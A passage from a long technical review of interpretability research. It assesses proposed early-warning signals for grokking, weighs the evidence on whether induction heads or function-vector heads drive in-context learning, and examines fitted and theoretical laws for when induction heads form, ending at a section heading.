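Xu fits a formula for the length of the warning, and for the command task it has an R² of 0.990 (an R² of 1 is a perfect fit). But the formula's input is the step at which the network grokked, which nobody knows in advance. A close fit is also almost guaranteed, because the length of the warning is the grokking time minus the alarm time, and the alarm usually comes so early that this length is mostly the grokking time itself.

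The paper reports no false positives, but it means only that six control networks trained without weight decay didn't grok. A false positive would be an alarm in one of those networks, and Xu doesn't report how many alarms there were. In the earlier work on modular arithmetic, the defect grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that never grokked, well past the tenfold growth the rule requires. The alarm might go off in most networks after enough training, whether or not they later grok.

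Xu also has some evidence that the curvature helps cause grokking. Suppressing the updates associated with it delayed or prevented grokking in all three tasks. Increasing the curvature sped up grokking in the bracket task, had mixed effects in the command task and had no effect in modular arithmetic. These results all come from one researcher's work on small synthetic tasks. A replication that counted alarms in the control runs would be a much better test of whether the signal is useful.

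### Spectral entropy as a warning signal

In the second paper, Truong and colleagues use spectral entropy to measure how widely a network spreads its internal activity. For 512 training questions, they record the 128 numbers that feed into the network's last layer, then find the independent directions in which those numbers vary. The entropy is 1 if the variation is equal in all 128 directions and 0 if it is all in one direction. Variation spread evenly over 16 directions would score 0.57.

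In ten networks learning to add modulo 97, the entropy fell from about 0.78 at the start to an average of 0.609 when they grokked, which is like going from about 44 equally used directions to 19. A formula fitted to these runs estimates the number of steps left before grokking as 245,000 × (entropy − 0.609)^1.65. At an entropy of 0.70, it gives about 4,700 steps.

The formula explains about half of the variation in the time remaining (R² = 0.543) on the runs used to fit it. The team estimates a 95 per cent interval of about ±6,000 steps for a single run, which is wide given that the average network groks at step 14,360.

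The abstract gives two figures that look much better, an average forecasting error of 4.1 per cent and an average warning of 12,370 steps, but they describe different forecasts. The 4.1 per cent is for forecasts made just before grokking. The team measured entropy every 200 steps, so simply predicting at that point that grokking would happen at the next measurement would have been off by at most 200 steps, or about 1.4 per cent of the average grokking time. Leaving each run out of the fit in turn gives a similar final error of 3.2 per cent, so overfitting isn't the main problem.

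The 12,370 steps are counted from the first moment the forecast was within 20 per cent of the right answer. Nobody watching the run could have recognised this moment, because calculating the error requires the actual grokking time. At the start of training, the formula already gives about 13,300 steps, which is close to the average for these runs. Some early forecasts may therefore have been accurate just because the runs were similar. The team compared entropy with six other predictors, including the parameter norm, but not with the average of earlier runs.

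The abstract also says that entropy fell below 0.609 before grokking in every run, by an average of 1,020 steps. This can't be right as stated, because 0.609 is the average entropy at grokking and at least one network grokked at 0.654. The 1,020 steps come from a different test, which detects a drop of more than 0.05 within five measurements. When the team trained networks to combine permutations, this test gave a warning in only five of ten runs, although all ten grokked.

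The threshold also gave a clear false alarm. When the team trained an attention-free network to add modulo 41, its entropy fell to 0.15, far below the threshold, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps.

Truong and colleagues conclude that low entropy is necessary for grokking but not sufficient. Their own intervention casts doubt on whether it is necessary. During training, they mixed a tenth of another example's internal activity into that of each example, which by their account kept entropy above the threshold. This delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps, but all ten networks still grokked.

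The Fourier account could have helped a forecaster recognise the false alarm. The team also measured how closely the main directions of variation followed waves in a + b. On a scale from 0 to 1, this alignment rose from about 0.25 to 0.62 between memorisation and grokking in the transformers that added modulo 97. In the network without attention, a similar measure never rose above about 0.05. The calculation checks every possible frequency, so a forecaster doesn't need to know which ones the finished network will use. Someone who knew that these networks add with waves could have seen that none were forming as the entropy fell.

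This is the best sign in any of these studies that knowing the circuit could improve a forecast. But it rests on one comparison between two kinds of network, and the team didn't build a forecast from it. A forecast based on the circuit would also need a different version for each kind of task, whereas entropy can be calculated for any network.

### Signals in language-model pretraining

Truong and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues that reports grokking-like changes in the pretraining of larger language models. The changes happened at different times, so a single date for grokking would be less meaningful in such a model, even if parts of its training resembled the small experiments.

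Neither warning signal has been shown to work at that scale. Truong and colleagues propose measuring entropy in Pythia, a family of public language models, and Xu lists models with billions of weights as untested. The norm-separation law would be harder to apply, because the delay it predicts begins when training accuracy reaches 99 per cent. A language model trained on ordinary text doesn't reach that accuracy, since a sentence can usually continue in several ways.

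Researchers could calculate entropy or curvature at any point in a language model's training, but they would still need to know what level to treat as a warning of grokking. The entropy at grokking differed between modular arithmetic and permutations, and the team suggests short pilot runs to find the level for each new task. A pilot run only helps if it lasts long enough to include the change, which for a large language model could mean running much of the training twice.

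## Do induction heads explain in-context learning?

Induction heads explain much of the improvement in a model's predictions as a text gets longer, but much less of its ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Both are called in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022 that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models, and they called their evidence preliminary and indirect. Later work has confirmed that the heads copy as described, but has found that other heads matter more for learning from examples.

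### How the circuit works

An attention head scores a position's relevance by comparing two lists of numbers: a query, computed from the current position, and a key, computed from the position being scored. The better they match, the higher the score.

Suppose a model has to continue "One red fox chased another red". Two heads in different layers can make "fox" more likely in three steps:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it.
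2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, "red", with this copied information and finds the best match at "fox".
3. The induction head attends to "fox" and raises its logit.

| Position | Token | Copied in by the previous-token head | Match with "red"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | – | No |
| 2 | red | One | No |
| 3 | fox | red | Yes |
| 4 | chased | fox | No |
| 5 | another | chased | No |
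| 6 | red (current) | another | No |

The first step is necessary because, in a model's first layer, the key for "fox" depends only on the token "fox". That key would be the same if the text began "One brown fox", so a head in that layer can't find the token that followed "red". This is why ordinary one-layer models don't form induction heads.

The Anthropic group had worked out this circuit from the weights of a two-layer, attention-only model. They couldn't do the same for large models, so Olsson and colleagues defined an induction head by the test with repeated random tokens. During the repeat, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token the first time (prefix matching) and makes the model more likely to predict it (copying).

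Heads that pass this test don't all use the same circuit. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the group saw signs of a different one, in which an earlier head finds the previous "red" and copies its position, 2, to the current token. The induction head then attends to the next position, 3. Finding induction heads in a new model therefore confirms the prediction that their behavior recurs, but doesn't show that the same circuit produces it.

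### Two meanings of in-context learning

In few-shot learning, the prompt contains several solved examples of a task followed by an unsolved one, such as "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Egypt:". Researchers measure how often the model gives the right answer.

Olsson and colleagues instead used the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, call this measure the token-loss difference. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that it can't isolate specific abilities, but said that overall loss correlates on average with performance on such tasks.

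One of their own results suggests that the two measures can disagree. After the early jump, the token-loss difference was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion weights. The large model predicted better throughout, but it gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens. If the token-loss difference measured few-shot learning, the two models should be about equally good at learning from examples, which is hard to believe. Olsson and colleagues found it strange that the difference barely changed with model size. They suggested that improving by the same amount is harder for a large model, because its loss is already lower at the 50th token.

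### The case made in 2022

In their 2022 study, which drew on more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads, Olsson and colleagues made six arguments and graded each one. The table gives their grades for the modest claim that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning.

| Argument | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear at the same time | Medium | Medium |
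| Changing the architecture shifts both together | Medium | Weak |
| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong | Not tested |
| Some induction heads also do more abstract tasks | – | Plausibility only |
| The way the circuit works implies that it should help | Strong | Medium |
| Small and large models look alike on these measurements | – | Analogy only |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates the overall evidence for the bolder claim, that induction heads account for most in-context learning, as strong in small attention-only models and medium in small models that also have MLP layers. In large models, it rates the evidence as medium and only correlational.

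The ablations are the strongest evidence. In the small attention-only models, almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads, and removing most other heads increased it. Olsson and colleagues attribute the increase to tokens that the model can predict either by copying or in other ways. When removing a head impairs the other ways, copying has more to improve, so the difference can grow even though the model has become worse at prediction.

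In the 13-billion-weight model, one head that passed the random-token test also worked on a text repeated in English, French and German. It attended to the word in the earlier version whose translation should come next. Another head worked on made-up two-word phrases, each labelled with a numbered category. At "January bird", it attended mainly to "April fish", which also pairs a month with an animal, rather than to "grey bird", which shares a word. It gave about 65 per cent of its attention to the right category.

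Olsson and colleagues thought such cases suggested a fuzzier rule, in which a head attends to earlier text similar to the current token and promotes tokens similar to what followed it. That would let induction heads do far more than repeat phrases. But these are a few chosen examples, and the translation head scored only 0.20 for copying, compared with 0.89 for a head that copied text literally.

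The first argument also has a weakness that more models of the same kind wouldn't fix. Each model was trained once, and all models trained on the same dataset saw the same text in the same order. Other abilities could have developed in the same window. The largest models also had only 14 or 15 saved checkpoints, so it is harder to judge how abruptly they changed.

### Smeared keys

To go beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could do the job of two. If one-layer models lack in-context learning because their keys contain nothing about the previous token, putting that information into the keys should fix it. They called the result a "smeared key":

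$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here k_j is the ordinary key at position j, and k_{j−1} is the key at the position before it. Each head has its own trainable number α, which the function σ converts to a value between 0 and 1. If that value is 1, the key is unchanged. If it is 0.1, the key at "fox" in the earlier example becomes one-tenth the ordinary key for "fox" and nine-tenths the key for "red". A query for "red" will then match the position of "fox" without a previous-token head.

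If induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, one-layer models should now go through the phase change. Olsson and colleagues added, more tentatively, that the change might come earlier in deeper models, which would no longer need to develop a previous-token head first. If induction heads were only one of several major causes, they expected part of the improvement to come early and the rest at the usual time.

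One-layer models with smeared keys developed in-context learning, and two-layer models with smeared keys developed it earlier than those without them. Olsson and colleagues judged that the results matched the predictions of the main hypothesis.

This is an intervention prediction, in a paper that mostly explains changes its authors had already seen. The paper doesn't record when they made the prediction, but they had little reason to try this particular change without knowing the circuit. The prediction about one-layer models could also easily have failed. For example, if one-layer models had lacked in-context learning simply because they were too small, smearing the keys wouldn't have helped much.

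The result could have other explanations, because smearing helps any mechanism that depends on which token came before, not only induction. The published results cover only the token-loss difference in models with one or two layers. Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, and warned that larger models might also use other mechanisms.

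### Function vectors

Larger models use another mechanism for few-shot learning. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes attention heads whose combined output represents the task in the prompt, such as giving the opposite of a word. Adding this output, called a function vector, to a model's internal activity can make the model do the task without examples. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), adding a function vector to a Google model with about two billion weights raised its accuracy at continuing an ABA pattern from 1 to 86 per cent. With random vectors of the same size, accuracy was 0.5 per cent.

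To find the heads responsible, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer teaches the task. They then replace one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises:

$$S_{\text{FV}} = P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{shuffled prompt, head restored}) - P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

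Yin and Steinhardt compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. In seven models, the top 2 per cent of heads by function-vector score did not overlap with the top 2 per cent by induction score. In the other five, the overlap was between 5 and 15 per cent. But the two scores were correlated, and in most models a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads.

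Because of this correlation, removing only the best induction heads could give misleading results, since some of those heads might matter for a different reason. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while sparing the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. They tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten solved examples in each prompt.

In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads in this way hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads hurt it substantially, and the gap grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. But induction heads mattered more for the token-loss difference in models with more than 345 million weights, although their advantage shrank in larger models.

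Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons why earlier work pointed to induction heads: it often used the token-loss difference, it didn't control for heads with both functions, and it sometimes studied only small models. They consider the choice of measure the most important. Their result contradicts the extrapolation to large models if "in-context learning" means few-shot learning, but it doesn't contradict the 2022 ablations of small models. Olsson and colleagues had warned that the extrapolation could fail, most likely because larger models could form other kinds of cooperating heads during the phase change.

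Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same split in models of around three billion weights. Removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, but reduced the token-loss difference less. The damage from removing induction heads also increased over a text of 4,096 tokens, while the damage from removing function-vector heads mostly levelled off. This makes sense if induction heads copy, since a longer text contains more to copy.

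The balance depends on architecture as well as size. Kapl and colleagues also trained models that apply the same block of layers twice, and models that start shallow and grow by duplicating layers. When enough induction heads were removed, both kinds lost more few-shot performance than an ordinary model did. In the model that grew, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four-layer network.

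Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found that some candidate function-vector heads support the right answer while others suppress it. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points across three models and two kinds of task. The models did poorly on these tasks to begin with. In one case, accuracy rose from 54.6 to 61.4 per cent, where guessing would give about 50.

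In one model Wang tested, removing both groups of heads barely changed the average preference for the right answer, although removing either group alone clearly shifted it. A small effect from removing a set of heads may therefore be the sum of large effects that cancel out. Yin and Steinhardt's comparison with random heads can't rule this out for induction heads.

### Do function-vector heads need induction heads first?

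Even if induction heads matter little for few-shot learning in a finished model, they might have been necessary earlier in training. In the seven models whose training Yin and Steinhardt could follow, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared. Many function-vector heads started out with high induction scores, which later fell, but no head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

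Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction heads are a simpler early version of function-vector heads, and suggest testing this by suppressing induction heads during training. They also consider whether function-vector heads combine induction with something else, but removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurt in-context learning a lot.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a model with a billion weights on ordinary text. Whenever a pair of tokens repeated an earlier pair, they left the second token out of the loss, so the model was not trained to predict it. These tokens made up 31.7 per cent of the text and remained in the model's input.

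This greatly weakened copying. By step 5,000, an ordinary model continued a repeated random sequence 93.7 per cent of the time, and the altered model 13.3 per cent. A control model, trained with equally many tokens left out at random, scored 93.5 per cent, so having fewer tokens to learn from wasn't the cause. During training, 12 of the ordinary model's 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80 per cent, compared with one in the altered model. The altered model also never went through the abrupt change.

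The altered model still learned from examples in its prompt. On 34 tasks whose answers a model has to produce rather than find in the question, it averaged 19.5 per cent and the ordinary model 20.6. In some prompts, another example had the same answer, so a model could be right by copying it. When Şahin and colleagues excluded those prompts, the altered model scored 22.1 per cent and the ordinary one 15.1. The two models learned to use examples at similar times, and function-vector heads still formed in the altered model.

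This kind of few-shot learning therefore doesn't require the abrupt, large-scale formation of induction heads. It's less clear whether it requires a few weak induction heads, because the altered model kept some ability to copy. The accuracies are also low, and the main comparison uses one training run of each kind, though two extra pairs of runs and a larger model gave similar results.

The same experiment also strengthens the 2022 claim that learning to copy causes the phase change. For large models, Olsson and colleagues had only correlational evidence for this. Şahin and colleagues removed the reward for copying in a fairly large model, and the phase change disappeared. The sudden jump in the ordinary model's token-loss difference also disappeared when they measured it only on tokens that the model couldn't predict by copying, so the jump reported in 2022 was probably real but mostly an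 improvement in copying.

### In-context learning that fades

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that in-context learning can disappear with more training. Olsson and colleagues' account gave no reason to expect this.

They trained 12-layer transformers to label handwritten characters. Each input contained eight labelled images and one unlabelled image, and three of the eight showed the same character as the unlabelled one. Each character always had the same label, so the network could either copy the label from the matching images or memorise each character's label.

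Singh and colleagues tested which method a network was using by giving it characters labelled 0 or 1 at random in each input. Only a network that used the labels in the input could score above 50 per cent. Accuracy on this test rose early and then slowly fell, while accuracy on memorised labels gradually improved. Training loss fell throughout, so the decline was not visible from the loss alone. An earlier study with the same settings stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy on the random-label test peaked, whereas most of these runs lasted 50 million.

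Making the network deeper didn't prevent the fading of in-context learning. Training on more kinds of character slowed it, and a penalty on large weights appeared to stop it, provided the penalty wasn't too strong. Singh and colleagues compare the fading to grokking in reverse, because the network moves from a general method to a narrower one. They infer that in-context learning needs a smaller weight norm, much as Varma and colleagues argue that generalising circuits do.

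This result doesn't show that language models lose in-context learning. Singh and colleagues didn't test large language models, and they trained their networks on the same 32,000 images many times. Olsson and colleagues never trained their models on the same text twice, which makes memorising much less useful. Kapl and colleagues found the same rise and decline in 2026, but they too used handwritten characters.

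Several of the same researchers later looked for the mechanism in a two-layer network. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found that the second-layer induction heads stayed almost unchanged when in-context learning faded, but heads in the first layer stopped attending to the previous token and attended to the current token instead. The second-layer heads then attended to the label that the network had memorised for the character and copied it from the input, even if it was next to the wrong image. Counting the second-layer heads that copy would not have revealed this change.

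To explain the timing, they wrote down a toy model in which two methods share parts:

$$L = \left(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \mu\right)\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2$$

In-context learning needs the parts a, b and c, and the memorising method needs d, b and c. The starred letters are the fully learned versions, and the symbol ⊗ multiplies the parts together, so a method works only when all of its parts are right. The shared parts, b and c, represent the second layer. The last term raises the loss when both a and d are kept, because they compete for the first layer. The constant μ is the error that in-context learning can't remove. In the simulation, d contained more numbers than a, so it took longer to learn. In-context learning therefore appeared first, then faded because only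 the memorising method could bring the loss to zero.

If μ is zero, the faster method should win permanently. Singh and colleagues therefore looked for data on which in-context learning would be as accurate as memorising. They reasoned that in-context learning was at a disadvantage because it had to match two different drawings of the same character, so they made the matching images identical to the unlabelled one. In-context learning then persisted in both the small network and a 12-layer one like those in the 2023 study. This was another successful prediction about the effect of an intervention, and it came from a model built on a detailed study of the circuit.

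Fading may not require an explanation in terms of heads, though. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) argues that a model is always learning to memorise its training tasks, but that the simpler approximations it learns along the way happen to generalise. If so, fading would be a general effect of longer training, and the circuits would only determine how it happens in a particular network.

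### Which parts of the 2022 account have held up?

The circuit's basic behaviour appears in many models. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top prefix-matching scores between 0.87 and 0.98 in eight small open models, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. Removing the best induction head clearly reduced copying in three of them but had weak or unclear effects in the GPT-2 models. Removing the layer of neurons beside it did at least as much damage, so copying doesn't depend on attention heads alone.

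Induction heads also remain essential for tasks that consist mostly of finding and continuing earlier patterns. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models learned to predict artificial token sequences from the prompt. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights did no better than chance. A model with 3 billion weights did much worse without them but still beat chance, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

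Olsson and colleagues' idea of fuzzy matching was partly right. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found induction heads that copy whole words or phrases by meaning, and showed that they are responsible for translating single words. Olsson and colleagues had guessed something close to this from their translation head, but they had suggested that the same heads do both literal and abstract copying. Feucht and colleagues found two sets of heads that work independently. When they removed the heads that copy token by token, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated verbatim.

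## Can the formation of induction heads be forecast?

Researchers can roughly forecast how many updates a small language model needs before it forms induction heads. The best formula uses only two training settings, so they can apply it before training starts, unlike most formulas for grokking. But it comes from fitting curves to finished runs. Theories based on the circuit itself describe how the timing changes in small synthetic tasks, and their predictions differ from the formula's on the effect of longer texts.

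### What delays the heads

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, trained a two-layer network to predict the label of an item after seeing eight other items, each followed by one of 32 labels. When the network had never seen the kinds of items in a sequence, it could answer only by finding the item that matched the ninth and copying its label. Its accuracy on these sequences rose slowly, then suddenly became perfect.

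Reddy suspected that during the slow phase the network was guessing one of the labels in the sequence, which would raise its accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. Measurements in six runs confirmed that, before each sudden change, the network began attending to the labels and predicting one of them.

Attention to labels regularly comes before induction heads, so it looks like a useful warning signal, but it isn't necessary for them. To test whether it was also a cause, Reddy built a simplified induction head with three adjustable numbers and fixed one of them at zero, so that the network could no longer favour labels over items. The sudden change still happened in the same way. Other warning signals could also come before induction heads without being necessary for them.

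With the remaining two numbers, the simplified head also reproduced the known effects of the training data. For example, more kinds of item, or more repeats of one kind within a sequence, favour in-context learning over memorising. An earlier study had already reported these effects, so reproducing them was accommodation rather than prediction.

Networks may also get stuck for a time on a simpler method. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) generated each training text from its own random rules for which symbol tends to follow which. The networks first gave every symbol the same probability, then learned to favour symbols that were common in the text. Later they changed rapidly to predicting from what had followed the current symbol earlier in the text, which requires an induction head. The researchers found evidence that learning to favour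 common symbols may delay this last change. If so, early improvement in the loss is a poor guide to when induction heads will form.

### Holding parts of the circuit fixed

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) intervened on a two-layer network during training. The network received two labelled images and had to label a third, which showed the same character as one of the first two. For a long time before induction heads formed, it chose between the two labels no more accurately than chance.

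To find out what was delaying the induction heads, they "clamped" parts of the circuit, making them work from the first training step as they do in the finished circuit, and let the network learn the rest. They reasoned that if several undeveloped parts depend on each other, each gets little training signal until the others improve, so the loss stays flat and then drops suddenly. If only one part is left to learn, the loss should fall smoothly from the start.

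| Clamped from the start | Left to learn | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Long plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token step | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | The previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop of about 50,000 steps |
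| The previous-token step and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |
| The previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smooth |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the sudden change comes from the previous-token step, matching and copying developing together. Most earlier work focused on matching and treated copying as easy.

They then used clamping to explain why the heads formed later when the data contained more kinds of character or more possible labels. More kinds of character slowed only the matching part, and more labels slowed only the copying part. They suggest that a larger vocabulary might therefore delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder.

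They also suggest a way to forecast. Each part of the circuit learns much faster by itself than the whole circuit does, so researchers could test new data on the separate parts instead of waiting for a full run. But heads affect each other's timing, so combining the separate results may not give the right forecast for the whole circuit. In one of their own results, each of the eight heads in the network's second layer could learn the task alone, but the head that developed second in the full network was the third slowest when trained alone.

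### Timing laws derived from theory

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, derived how long a simple model stays on the plateau. The model has to find the one relevant token among n tokens and learn how to turn it into the right answer. Attention starts out uniform, so the relevant token gets only 1/n of it and hardly affects the output. The output weights have to learn from this weak signal first. Only then does it help to concentrate attention on the right token, after which each improvement speeds up the other. The time on the plateau is approximately

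$$t \approx \frac{n\sqrt{d}}{2}\,\ln\left(\varepsilon\, n\sqrt{d}\right)$$

Here d is how many numbers represent each token, and ε is the share of the starting loss that must disappear before the plateau counts as over. With 512 tokens, 64 numbers per token and ε at 0.8, the formula gives about 16,600 units of time. With 1,024 tokens, it gives about 36,000.

In simulations of this model, the plateau grew with n to the power 0.99 and d to the power 0.49, almost exactly as the theory implies. In a standard transformer, the exponents were 0.80 and 1.29, so the theory correctly predicts that the plateau grows with both n and d, but not the exponents.

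Zucchet and colleagues next trained transformers on a task that requires an induction head. Each sequence contained P pairs of tokens followed by the first token of one pair, and the network had to give the second. With V different tokens in the vocabulary, the number of steps before accuracy reached 5 per cent followed

$$t = 0.55\,V^{0.79}\,P^{2.25}$$

with an R² of 0.982. Doubling the number of pairs makes the heads take 4.8 times as long. A larger vocabulary also delays them, as Singh and colleagues had suggested, although this task doesn't show whether matching or copying is responsible.

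These constants are an in-sample fit. The exponent of 2.25 is much higher than in the simple model, and Zucchet and colleagues guess that this is because an induction head needs two attention patterns, each of which adds to the exponent.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if all the weights of a simplified two-layer network start at zero, training can change only 19 independent quantities, however large the network is. In the paper's experiments, three of these grew large: the strengths of the previous-token step, matching and copying. Induction heads formed just as quickly when the other 16 were fixed at zero.

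With P pairs in the sequence, the three develop like this:

1. **Copying** comes first. Both layers start by averaging over the whole sequence, so the right label makes up only about 1/P of what reaches the output. Copying therefore takes time proportional to P.
2. **Matching** comes second. It relies on the first layer to carry each item to its label, and averaging dilutes that signal too. Its learning signal is proportional to 1/P², so it takes time proportional to P².
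3. **The previous-token step** comes last. Once the other two work, it gets a strong signal and develops quickly.

The parts of the circuit form in the reverse of the order in which the finished circuit uses them. For long sequences, doubling the number of pairs should make the circuit take about four times as long to form.

The proven exponent of 2 is close to the 2.25 that Zucchet and colleagues measured, even though the two teams trained their networks differently. This is the best example in the work on timing of a circuit explaining a measured number. But the theorem gives only how fast the delay grows, not how many steps it will last. It also assumes that the inputs don't overlap at all and that the question always concerns the last pair.

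### A timing law for ordinary text

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, by Aoyama and colleagues, gives a formula for when induction heads form in language models trained on ordinary text. They trained models with 50 to 350 million weights on a billion tokens of web text, varying the batch size B (how many texts each update uses) and the context size C (how many tokens each text contains). They also included six public Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion weights.

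For each model, they tracked the highest prefix-matching score of any head and fitted three straight lines to the curve. They took the first bend, where the score starts to rise quickly, as the moment of formation. The number of training tokens at that point is approximately

$$N = T\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}, \qquad T = e^{13.26} \approx 574{,}000$$

The Pythia models used a batch size of 1,024 and a context size of 2,048. The formula gives 574,000 × 78.8 × 18.1, or about 0.8 billion tokens. Each update uses about 2.1 million tokens, so the heads should begin to form after about 390 updates.

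Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates needed for induction heads to form by 23 per cent but increases the number of tokens needed by 55 per cent. This may help explain why estimates in earlier studies of when the heads form range from 64 million to 3 billion tokens.

Model size made no detectable difference to when induction heads formed, across models from 50 million to 7 billion weights. Researchers could therefore measure the timing in a cheap small model and use it to forecast the timing in an expensive large one with the same settings. However, every model above 350 million weights was a Pythia model with the same batch and context sizes, so the exponents come from the smaller models.

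### How good is the fit?

The predicted and observed numbers of tokens have a correlation of 0.986, which is less impressive than it sounds. Both are a number of updates multiplied by the same batch size (B) and context length (C), and B × C varies greatly between models, which raises the correlation.

In six of the settings, which Aoyama and colleagues ran three times each, induction heads formed after anywhere from about 800 to 20,000 updates. Even if someone wrongly assumed that every model needs the same number of updates, the predicted token counts would still have a correlation of 0.98 with the observed ones on a logarithmic scale.

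Predicting the number of updates is a fairer test. The team fitted the formula to 28 of its 35 models, predicted the number for the other seven, and repeated this until it had left out every model once. The R² on the held-out models was between 0.77 and 0.93, so the formula works on runs that weren't used to fit it. But the team never held out a whole range of settings, such as all the largest batches. Most held-out models had settings close to those of a model used in the fit, and the Pythia models usually had exact matches.

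The exponents are also somewhat unstable. When the team refitted the formula to the six repeated settings, the exponent of B for updates changed from −0.37 to −0.47, which is outside the original 95 per cent interval. For the Pythia settings, this lowers the forecast from 390 updates to about 330. The difference would be larger for bigger batches.

### How much repetition do the heads need?

Learning to copy doesn't help a model predict its training text if that text never repeats itself. Aoyama and colleagues therefore trained 60 small models on artificial text in which they controlled two quantities, frequency and reliability. Frequency is how often a token in the text is one that has appeared earlier. Reliability is how often a repeated token is followed by the same token as before. If "red" appears twice, and "fox" follows it both times, the second "red" counts towards both frequency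 and reliability.

They fitted a curve to the models' final prefix-matching scores. The score passes 0.5 approximately where

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

At a frequency of 0.1, the formula puts the boundary at a reliability of 0.37. In models trained at that frequency, heads formed at a reliability of 0.3 but not at 0.2, so the true boundary is somewhat lower. In a further experiment at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed in only one of nine kinds of artificial text, the one in which a few words were very common, words fell into categories and each word depended on the one before. Near the boundary, then, frequency and reliability aren't enough to predict whether heads will form.

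The formula does much worse on ordinary text. The team measured a frequency of about 0.17 and a reliability of about 0.07 in its web text when cut into pieces of 64 tokens. The formula requires a reliability of about 0.3, or about 0.23 after adjusting for the artificial texts having repeats only in their second half. Yet models trained on this web text with a context of 64 formed induction heads.

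One possible reason is that the artificial text spread its repeats evenly over all tokens. In real text, some words, such as the parts of an unusual name, probably repeat far more reliably than others, and these could be enough to make copying useful. The team leaves open whether spreading repeats evenly is a reasonable way to imitate language. The boundary describes these 60 models but can't yet be used to predict whether a new dataset will produce induction heads.

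### Do longer texts delay the heads or speed them up?

In the formula for ordinary text, doubling the context size reduces the number of updates by 35 per cent, but in the synthetic tasks, longer sequences greatly increase it.

Aoyama and colleagues think both results are right. A longer text gives the model more tokens to learn from in each update and contains more repeats, both of which should help. But it also makes the right earlier token harder to find. In Zucchet and colleagues' task, each sequence contains only one question, so a longer sequence mostly adds difficulty. In ordinary text, a model learns from every token, and the two benefits seem to outweigh the added difficulty.

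The helpful effects may eventually level off, in which case longer contexts would start to delay the heads in language models too. Models with a batch size of 128 show some sign of this, as their heads may form later at the longest contexts, up to 4,096 tokens. The team isn't sure that the reversal is systematic or that difficulty causes it. If the explanation is correct, the formula works only up to some context size and then gets the direction of the effect wrong.

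The two teams also found different effects of repetition. In Zucchet and colleagues' task, repeating the relevant pair within a sequence made the heads form up to four times sooner. In ordinary text, more repetition made the heads stronger. They also tended to form earlier, but with so few models this could be chance.

### Detecting stages from the loss landscape

Other researchers have looked for stages of training without deciding beforehand which circuit to track. They use singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies how many ways of changing a model's weights leave its loss almost the same. In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), Hoogland and colleagues estimated a measure of this at saved checkpoints of a small two-layer language model. They used the places where the estimate rose and levelled off to divide training into stages, some of which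 matched the development of previous-token heads and induction heads. But they found the boundaries by looking at the whole curve after training, so the method detected the change without forecasting it.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) used related measurements to map how a model's structure develops. The map showed the induction circuit forming, along with a previously unreported structure that keeps track of spaces. Because the paper discovered this second structure in a model that already existed, the finding was not a prediction of a new phenomenon.

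### Moving the circuit into a new model

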